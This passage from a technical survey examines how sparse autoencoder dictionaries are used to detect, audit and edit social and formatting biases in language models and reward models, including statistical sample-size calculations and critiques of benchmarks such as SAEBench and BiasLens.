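Other researchers have used similar edits on biases that don't concern groups of people. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits reward models, which score answers when chatbots are trained. Many of these models prefer answers with headings and bold type, even when a plainly formatted answer is more accurate. Sun and colleagues compared 500 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, chose the ten latents that responded most consistently to the difference, and switched them off in six reward models.

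Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points on questions where the wrong answer had the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points where the right answer did, as expected when an unfair advantage is removed. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of question shrank from about 42 points to 30, so most of the bias remained.

Sun and colleagues replaced the activations with edited reconstructions without adding back the reconstruction error. Reconstruction alone changed the models' scores, so some of the effect may come from reconstruction rather than from the ten latents. Testing reconstructions with every latent left on would show how much.

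The choice of latents mattered here too. Editing latents chosen using the reward model Tulu raised its overall accuracy from 66.5% to 68.1%, but editing latents chosen using a different reward model lowered it to 60.0%. With the second set, accuracy fell even on questions where both answers had the same formatting, so editing those latents must have removed something that Tulu used to judge content.

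In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) report a case where editing latents did not reduce the bias. When they told MedGemma-27B, a medical model, that most of its colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer, 135 of its 1,273 answers changed from right to wrong. Switching off the latents that responded most strongly to the hint corrected none of the 135.

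Subtracting a dense direction (the average change in activation caused by the hint) corrected 21.9% while preserving 91.2% of the answers that the model got right without a hint. Using separate directions for two kinds of question raised the correction rate to 29.2% but preserved only 73% of the originally correct answers.

Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz conclude that the bias is spread over many latents that change from layer to layer. Another possibility is that the dictionaries fit the model poorly. They came from Gemma Scope 2, which Google built for the general Gemma 3 models, and the researchers chose versions with only 10 to 20 active latents per token. Much of the response to the hint may have been in the reconstruction error.

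### What an average score can hide

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared how steering against social bias affects pretrained and fine-tuned language models. In pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the aggregate scores hid the difference.

For example, suppose a model completes 100 sentences, and 50 completions are stereotyped, 30 go against the stereotype and 20 are unrelated to it. A bias score that ignores unrelated completions would be 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. One edit turns ten stereotyped completions into ones that go against the stereotype. Another turns the 20 unrelated completions into ones that go against the stereotype. Both edits lower the score to 50%, but only the first reduces the number of stereotyped completions.

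The image experiment by Wu and colleagues may have a similar problem. Their direction is always men minus women and $\gamma$ is always negative, so the formula moves every profession towards women. This should reduce the skew for plumbers, whom the generator presumably draws mostly as men, but increase it for nurses, whom it presumably draws mostly as women. A single average over 83 professions combines the two effects, which might be one reason it changed so little for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

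Shan and Mueller's measure has a related weakness if it pools all professions, as the formula suggests. A model that labelled every nurse a woman and every engineer a man could then score zero if the totals were equal.

Results can also depend heavily on the benchmark. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) built dense steering vectors for eight kinds of social bias and tuned them on BBQ. The vectors improved results by an average of 12.8% on BBQ but only 1% on StereoSet, another test of stereotypes. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026) finds that methods can pass checks that steering changes the target, and only the target, yet still compromise a model's safety in ways that appear only in robustness tests.

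### Is the dictionary or the edit to blame?

Edits that don't use a sparse autoencoder can also increase bias. Bărbălau and colleagues report FairFace results for two such methods, which adjust the search phrase instead. One raised the divergence from 0.130 with no edit to 0.340, and the other raised it to 0.426, a larger increase than masking caused on CelebA.

Sun and colleagues found something similar when they subtracted the average effect of formatting from the activations. Before the subtraction, one reward model was right 89% of the time when the right answer had the better formatting, and 47% of the time when the wrong answer did. Afterward, the figures were 21% and 82%, so a preference for formatting had become a stronger preference against it. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that debiasing needs a sparse dictionary. But they subtracted the full average at every edited layer,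 and changes carry forward from one layer to the next, so the subtractions may have added up to far more than the original effect. A weaker subtraction at a single layer would be a fairer comparison.

A dictionary can even make an edit safer. On CelebA, Bărbălau and colleagues removed the direction that a classifier learned from CLIP's raw vectors, and the divergence rose from 0.114 to 0.146. When they removed a direction built from 16 latents instead, the divergence fell to 0.079. They suggest that limiting the classifier to a few latents stops it from using accidental correlations in the photographs. The method works only if the latents are well chosen and don't contain those correlations themselves.

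Some side effects probably depend on which latent is edited. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, used statistics computed before steering, such as how often latents are active together, to forecast which edits in four language models would be inconsistent or disturb unrelated features. But two latents can be active together because the model links their concepts, because the text does, or because the dictionary has mixed them.

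To attribute an increase in bias to the dictionary, researchers would have to show that the edited latent has a larger association gap than the base model. They would also have to show that an equally strong edit along the model's own direction for the concept increases bias less. The editing studies measured effects on searches, images and answers, but didn't compare association gaps.

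## What detection and monitoring would be needed?

Muhamed and colleagues recommended choosing data carefully, detecting bias during training and continuing to monitor afterwards, but did not say how to do any of this. The table lists tests for each recommendation, based on the association gaps in the model ($G_M$) and the dictionary ($G_D$) and on the coverage gap.

| Recommendation | Test | What it can detect | What it misses | Closest published experiment |
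|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Count how often groups and concepts occur together in the dictionary corpus | Correlations that could cause hedging | What training does with them | Counts for OLMo's pretraining corpus |
| Data | Train dictionaries for one model on balanced and skewed text | Bias that comes from the dictionary corpus | Bias that the model already has | Chat against web text, with no social attribute |
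| Detection | Reconstruction error by group | Information that the dictionary drops | Hedging or absorption in well-reconstructed text | Errors by language |
| Detection | Recall of a latent by group | Cases on which the latent is silent | Which other latent took over | First letters of words |
| Detection | Texts that differ only in the attribute | Responses to the attribute itself | Bias that depends on a fuller context | Names in mortgage applications |
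| Detection | $G_D$ against $G_M$ | Whether the dictionary inherited, amplified, introduced or weakened a bias | Errors in the probe for $G_M$ | None for a demographic attribute |
| Detection | Repeats with new random seeds | Accidents of one training run | Artefacts common to every run | Matching of latents between seeds |
| Monitoring | Repeat the detection tests after every change | Gaps that appear later | Changes between tests | Reconstruction before and after fine-tuning |

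Only comparing $G_D$ with $G_M$ can show that a dictionary amplifies a bias. The other tests help find the cause, or reveal a group that the dictionary describes badly.

### Balanced and skewed corpora

Counting takes little compute, but the effect of a correlation depends on the dictionary's size and sparsity penalty. Training a set of dictionaries on each of two corpora would measure the effect directly. Suppose 80% of the nurses in one corpus are women and 50% in the other, and the corpora are otherwise alike. Both sets of dictionaries describe the same model, so $G_M$ is fixed. If the average $G_D$ differs between the two sets by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the corpus.

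Each corpus needs several dictionaries, because the seed alone can change which latents a dictionary learns. If $G_D$ had a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about six dictionaries per corpus. Nobody seems to have measured the actual standard deviation.

Other measurements suggest that the variation between training seeds could be large. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary with three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. On nine of those measures, the best variant was different for each seed, so someone who trained each variant once would have picked a winner largely by chance.

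### How many texts an audit needs

The recall of a "nurse" latent is the share of texts about nurses on which it is active. Suppose that an auditor wants to distinguish a recall of 0.90 for female nurses from 0.80 for male nurses. The usual formula for the number of texts per group is

$$n=\frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

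Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two recalls and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.85. $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). The formula gives 199, or about 200 texts about nurses of each gender.

That is enough to test one latent chosen in advance. An auditor who tests all 16,384 latents of a dictionary at the 5% level should expect about 820 false alarms even if no latent treats the groups differently. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises $z_{\alpha/2}$ to 4.67 and the requirement to about 770 texts per group. The auditor can lower the test's requirement to about 340 texts per group by first searching for suspicious latents in a separate set of texts, then testing only the ten most suspicious.

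Smaller differences take many more texts to detect. Distinguishing a recall of 0.90 from 0.85 takes about 690 texts per group for a single latent. Showing that two groups are treated alike also takes more texts than finding a large difference. If the true recall is 0.90 for both groups, the auditor needs about 620 texts per group to show that the recalls differ by less than 0.05. Finding no significant difference in 50 texts is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

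An auditor needs fewer texts if they are paired. The auditor writes a biography, then makes a second version with a different name and pronouns. Suppose the latent is active only on the woman's version in 12% of pairs and only on the man's in 2%. About 110 pairs are enough to detect this, which is the same ten-point gap. Pairing also keeps the concept equally present in both groups, as the definition of an association gap requires.

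However, changing a name can also change the age or social class that a reader infers, and some sentences, such as those about pregnancy, no longer make sense after the change. Pairs also leave out the many other differences between real texts about two groups, such as the clinical details in Ahsan and Wallace's hospital notes. An audit therefore also needs natural texts.

### Finding the model's own gap

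A dense probe is the obvious way to measure $G_M$, because it detects a known concept at least as well as a dictionary does. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they tried several methods and kept whichever did best on validation data. When they included probes trained on dictionary latents among the options, those probes were chosen for 14 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. The latents gave no overall advantage when training data were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong.

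But a dense probe can also learn a correlation in its training texts. In one task, distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's, a single latent scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, although it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. In this dataset, ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop and people's texts in a space. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it too was most active on punctuation.

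The same error could lead an auditor to conclude that a dictionary inherited a bias that it actually introduced. The invented model from earlier represents "nurse" as $n$ and "female" as $g$, with no association gap. If the probe's training texts contain only female nurses ($n+g$) and men in other jobs (zero), the classifier that separates them by the widest margin reads along $n+g$. On a scale where a female nurse reads 1, a male nurse reads 0.5, so the auditor measures a $G_M$ of 0.5 although the true gap is zero. The hedged latent from the earlier calculation has a gap of 0.46 on the same scale, so its bias would appear to come from the model.

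Balanced training texts do not fully solve this. Suppose instead that the model is biased and adds half a unit of $n$ to every text about a woman, nurse or not. A widest-margin probe trained on equal numbers of all four combinations of job and gender reads along $2n-g$. The $-g$ term cancels the model's bias, so the probe shows no gender gap.

A simpler method that works in both cases is to subtract the average activation on texts that aren't about nurses from the average on texts that are, with equal numbers of men and women in each set. The result is $n$ for both models. Along $n$, there is no gap in the unbiased model and a gap of 0.5 in the biased one. Real activations are messier, so an auditor should report the gap along both directions. A large disagreement between the two gaps would be a reason to withhold a verdict.

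### Labels as a source of error

A label alone is not enough to choose which latent to compare with the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian subjects almost perfectly, with a score of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent, for mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. Its label was accurate for English but did not include this limitation.

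In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 to repeat some of Anthropic's work on features. They had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. They note that automatic labels depend only on the passages that activate a latent, not on how it affects the model's output, and ask whether a tidy label could hide that a latent's activity depends on context.

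The standard test of labels is poorly suited to detecting a latent that mixes occupation and gender. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used collection of tests for dictionaries, checks each label on 14 passages, four that activate the latent and ten chosen at random. Suppose a latent labelled "nurse" responds only to female nurses, 1% of passages concern nurses, and a fifth of those nurses are men. The ten random passages would then include a male nurse only about 2% of the time. The rest of the time, the label could get a perfect score.

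A test for this error has to include male nurses, female doctors and female patients. If the latent is active on female nurses but not on male ones, "female nurse" is the better label. If it is also somewhat active on female doctors, it probably mixes the concepts "nurse" and "female". An auditor should also check for absorption by looking at which other latents are active when the "nurse" latent is inactive on a nurse.

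### Measuring bias through a dictionary

Some researchers have used dictionaries to measure a model's bias directly. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, introduce a method called BiasLens that needs no labelled test set. To find out whether a model associates doctors more with men or with women, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes sentences about doctors. At every layer of the model under study, a classifier learns to separate the activations on these sentences from those on random web text. The classifier's weights, scaled to length one, give a direction for "doctor" at that layer.
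2. The model reads a neutral prompt, such as "This is a description of the person". At each layer, the method adds the "doctor" direction in small steps until the classifier is 99.9% confident that the text concerns a doctor.
3. A dictionary encodes the final layer's activation with and without this steering. The method normalises the two sets of latents and subtracts one from the other, which gives a vector $C$ for "doctor".
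4. The method repeats these steps for "male" and "female" and computes the score

$$S=\left|\cos(C_{\text{doctor}},C_{\text{male}})-\cos(C_{\text{doctor}},C_{\text{female}})\right|.$$

A score of zero means "doctor" is equally similar to both genders. The absolute value hides which gender is closer, so two models with opposite biases can get the same score.

Gao and colleagues compared BiasLens with six existing measures on three models. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two measures rank the concepts identically and −1 when the rankings are reversed.

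| Existing measure | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 difference | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Equal-opportunity difference | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Individual fairness | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| SEAT | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The abstract reports correlations above 0.85, but only four of the 18 correlations are that high. The paper's text also gives the equal-opportunity figure on Gemma 2 2B as 0.43, not 0.14.

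The first four measures concern how well the model identifies positive restaurant and film reviews. Each correlation is based on only six concepts, such as food and service, so 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours, and −0.94 means that one is almost the reverse of the other. The high correlations are also weak evidence about social bias, since they concern whether the model links "food" with praise or complaint. Only SEAT, which compares the similarity of sentence representations, and perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to a sentence, tested gender and occupation.

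The disagreement is only partly due to BiasLens. On Llama, F1 difference and equal-opportunity difference also disagree with each other, with a correlation of −0.6, so no new measure could agree closely with both. F1 difference compares the model's overall accuracy on reviews that mention a concept with its accuracy on reviews that don't, while equal-opportunity difference compares how often it recognises the positive reviews in each group.

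BiasLens has a more basic limitation for auditing a dictionary. If hedging has put some of "male" into a "doctor" latent, the score rises even when the model itself is unbiased. GPT-4o's sentences could also raise the score if most of the doctors in them are men. Computing the same score from the raw final-layer activations, without the dictionary, would give a model score to compare with the dictionary score.

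### With and without a dictionary

Labroo and colleagues made that kind of comparison when they learned directions for speakers' attributes both from raw activations and through a dictionary. Their measure of influence is how far each direction $d$ points away from the gradient of the predicted grade $\hat y$, the direction that raises the grade fastest:

$$B=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\cos(d,\nabla_h\hat y_i)\right).$$

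The average covers $N$ speakers, and a value of 1 means no effect on the grade.

The dictionary made attributes easier to detect. Classifiers for first languages such as Thai or Japanese did no better than chance when trained on the raw activations of some layers, but every classifier trained on latents did better than chance. Yet the dictionary usually made the attributes seem less influential, as with the rise from 0.52 to 0.92 for Dutch speakers in the transcript grader's second layer. Labroo and colleagues explain that a dictionary trained to reconstruct activations is not trained to preserve a direction's alignment with the grade.

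The measurements were also noisier through the dictionary. Over five seeds, the value for gender in the same layer was 1.11 (standard deviation 0.02) from raw activations and 1.09 (standard deviation 0.12) through the dictionary. An auditor who used only the dictionary could not have distinguished this small effect from no effect.

The dictionary for that layer was unusual because it used 16 active latents to describe an activation with only 20 dimensions. Even so, the study shows that a dictionary can be better for detecting an attribute but worse for measuring its effect.

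Labroo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers deliberately gave a grader a bias about speakers' first language, then checked that their method recovered it. An auditor of sparse autoencoder dictionaries could use a similar control by fine-tuning a small model to associate one group with an occupation, then checking that the tests find the planted association at about the right size.

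### The bias tests in SAEBench

SAEBench includes a test called spurious correlation removal, an automated version of SHIFT, which Muhamed and colleagues used to remove gender from an occupation classifier. The test switches off a fixed number of the latents that contribute most to a separate gender classifier. Its score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that is achieved, as in the experiment by Gadgil and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues run the test on four pairs of professions, including surgeons and psychologists, and four pairs of product categories, where the unwanted signal is whether a review is positive.

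A related test, targeted probe perturbation, trains a probe for each of several classes and switches off the latents most important to one class at a time. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy without the latents for class $i$, the score is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}(A_j-A_{i,j})-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\ne j}(A_j-A_{i,j}).$$

A high score here means that removing the latents for "dentist" damages the dentist probe but not the others. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would give the best dictionaries the lowest scores. The classes are five professions and five product categories, so the test doesn't cover gender or any other demographic attribute.

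Chanin, who also helped to write SAEBench, now advises against both tests, partly because their scores are noisy. Chanin scored the same dictionary five times, using a different evaluation seed each time. With ten latents switched off, the dictionary averaged 0.174 on spurious correlation removal, and two dictionaries would have to differ by at least 0.031 for a single run of each to tell them apart. With 500 latents switched off, that threshold rose to 0.086. Scores on both tests with 500 latents switched off also fell as dictionaries trained for longer, which would imply that training makes a dictionary worse.

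A more serious problem is that, on artificial data, two tests did not reliably give better dictionaries higher scores. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) creates activations from known features that overlap, form hierarchies and occur together, so researchers can compare a dictionary with the true features. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on such data and added a perfect one built from the true features. On spurious correlation removal with ten latents switched off, 11 of the trained dictionaries beat the perfect one. With 500 switched off, better dictionaries tended to score lower. Scores on targeted probe perturbation with ten latents had almost no correlation with how closely a dictionary matched the true directions.

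The faults in the spurious correlation removal test may help explain the puzzling scores that Chanin and colleagues reported earlier for their balanced Matryoshka dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka dictionaries outperformed others on this test by 30–40%. Those margins are too large to be evaluation noise, but because the test ranks a perfect dictionary below trained ones, they don't establish that Matryoshka dictionaries separate gender from profession better.

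SynthSAEBench might be more useful for testing the audit itself. A researcher could label one of its artificial features "female" and another "nurse", vary how often they occur together, and check whether comparing $G_D$ with $G_M$ gives the right result. The true feature strengths are known, so $G_M$ wouldn't depend on a probe.

### Grading a claim about bias

The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues grades evidence by the claim it supports, not by the quality of the paper. This is their scheme in shortened form, with "edits" in place of task control in general:

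| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the latent | Selected passages on which it is active | The label predicts activity on unseen passages | Near misses and counterexamples, and comparison with similar latents |
| The latent predicts something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a baseline | Tests on other kinds of data, equal supervision for the baseline, and checks for confounding |
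| The model uses the latent | It is active when the behaviour occurs | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Matched changes to the text, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
| Edits achieve a goal | A few successful examples | An improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Equally well-chosen baselines, and tests of robustness and persistence |

The same study can receive different grades for different claims. Ahsan and Wallace's steering experiment is moderate evidence that the latent for Black patients can affect predictions of belligerence, but it lacks the matched text changes required for the next level of evidence. Simbeck and Mahran's count of latents shared between Islam and violence is weak evidence for any description of those latents because it includes no near-miss examples.

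The survey has no row for the claim that a dictionary amplifies a bias, but its pattern can be extended to cover it. A gap in a single latent would be weak evidence. A clearly larger gap in the latent than in the model, measured on unseen pairs with a carefully chosen direction, would be moderate evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the result held across seeds, with a balanced dictionary corpus and with another architecture, and if other latents did not cancel the difference.

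### When to repeat the tests

An audit describes one model and one dictionary at one time, but developers often fine-tune a model after a dictionary has been trained for it. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Drift* why checking only reconstruction error would then be misleading. They trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. Moving from web text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The old dictionaries were only about 9% worse than new ones trained on the chat models.

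The active latents changed much more. Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through both versions of a model and selected the 13–17% of tokens whose activations had changed most. For each token, they divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in either. The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since each dictionary keeps 100 latents active, about 18 to 67 of them stayed the same.

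Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift. Some of this change may come from pairs of similar latents becoming active in place of each other, which would matter less. The figures also come from the most altered tokens and don't compare groups. But they show that a dictionary can keep reconstructing a model well while a latent becomes active on different texts. A "nurse" latent that passed an audit on the base model could have a new gap between groups, or a new meaning, in the chat model.

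The OLMo experiments suggest that the model's own gap can also change, so both $G_M$ and $G_D$ need to be measured again after any change to the model's weights. Recall needs to be tested again for new labels, a new activation threshold or, as the "living room" latent shows, a new language or subject. Retraining the dictionary means starting again, because the old latents may have no counterparts in the new one.

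Continuous monitoring also requires larger samples. If an operator tests one latent every month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Correcting for 12 tests raises the number of texts needed per group in the nurse example from about 200 to 350. The texts also need labels for group and occupation. Without them, the operator might notice that the "nurse" latent has become less active, but couldn't tell whether it was failing to activate on texts about male nurses or users were writing less about nursing.

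### Searching for unknown biases

All of these tests begin with a bias that someone already suspects. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that the negative results about dictionaries mostly concern concepts that researchers named in advance, and cites the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues as an example. It argues that dictionaries are better at finding which of many thousands of concepts matters.

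They propose using dictionaries to discover how models stereotype groups and which features of a text influence automated decisions. As an example, they describe a study of the human judgements used to train chatbots. Researchers used a dictionary to look for features that predicted which of two responses people preferred. They found that people often chose toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

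The argument also implies a way to work around unreliable latents. Once a search has suggested a concept, people or another model can label the texts for it directly, and researchers can test the association without the latent. This test should show whether the dictionary mixed two concepts or had a misleading label. For example, an auditor might find a latent that predicts rejected loan applications, learn that it responds to a certain kind of address, and then change only the address in a set of applications.

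Kantamneni and colleagues give a partial counterexample. One dictionary latent led them to wrongly labelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, but they later found that an ordinary classifier on raw activations identified the same kind of error, so the discovery may not have required a dictionary. They acknowledge, however, that a dictionary can separate a result into several features, while the classifier gives only one broad direction.

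Concepts missing from a dictionary are a bigger problem when the dictionary is used to search for biases. Direct labelling can rule out a false suspicion, but it can't recover a bias that the search missed. If rare concepts are the least likely to have latents, the search will most often miss biases against small groups. Searching several dictionaries trained on different corpora would reduce this risk, as would looking for differences between groups in the reconstruction error.
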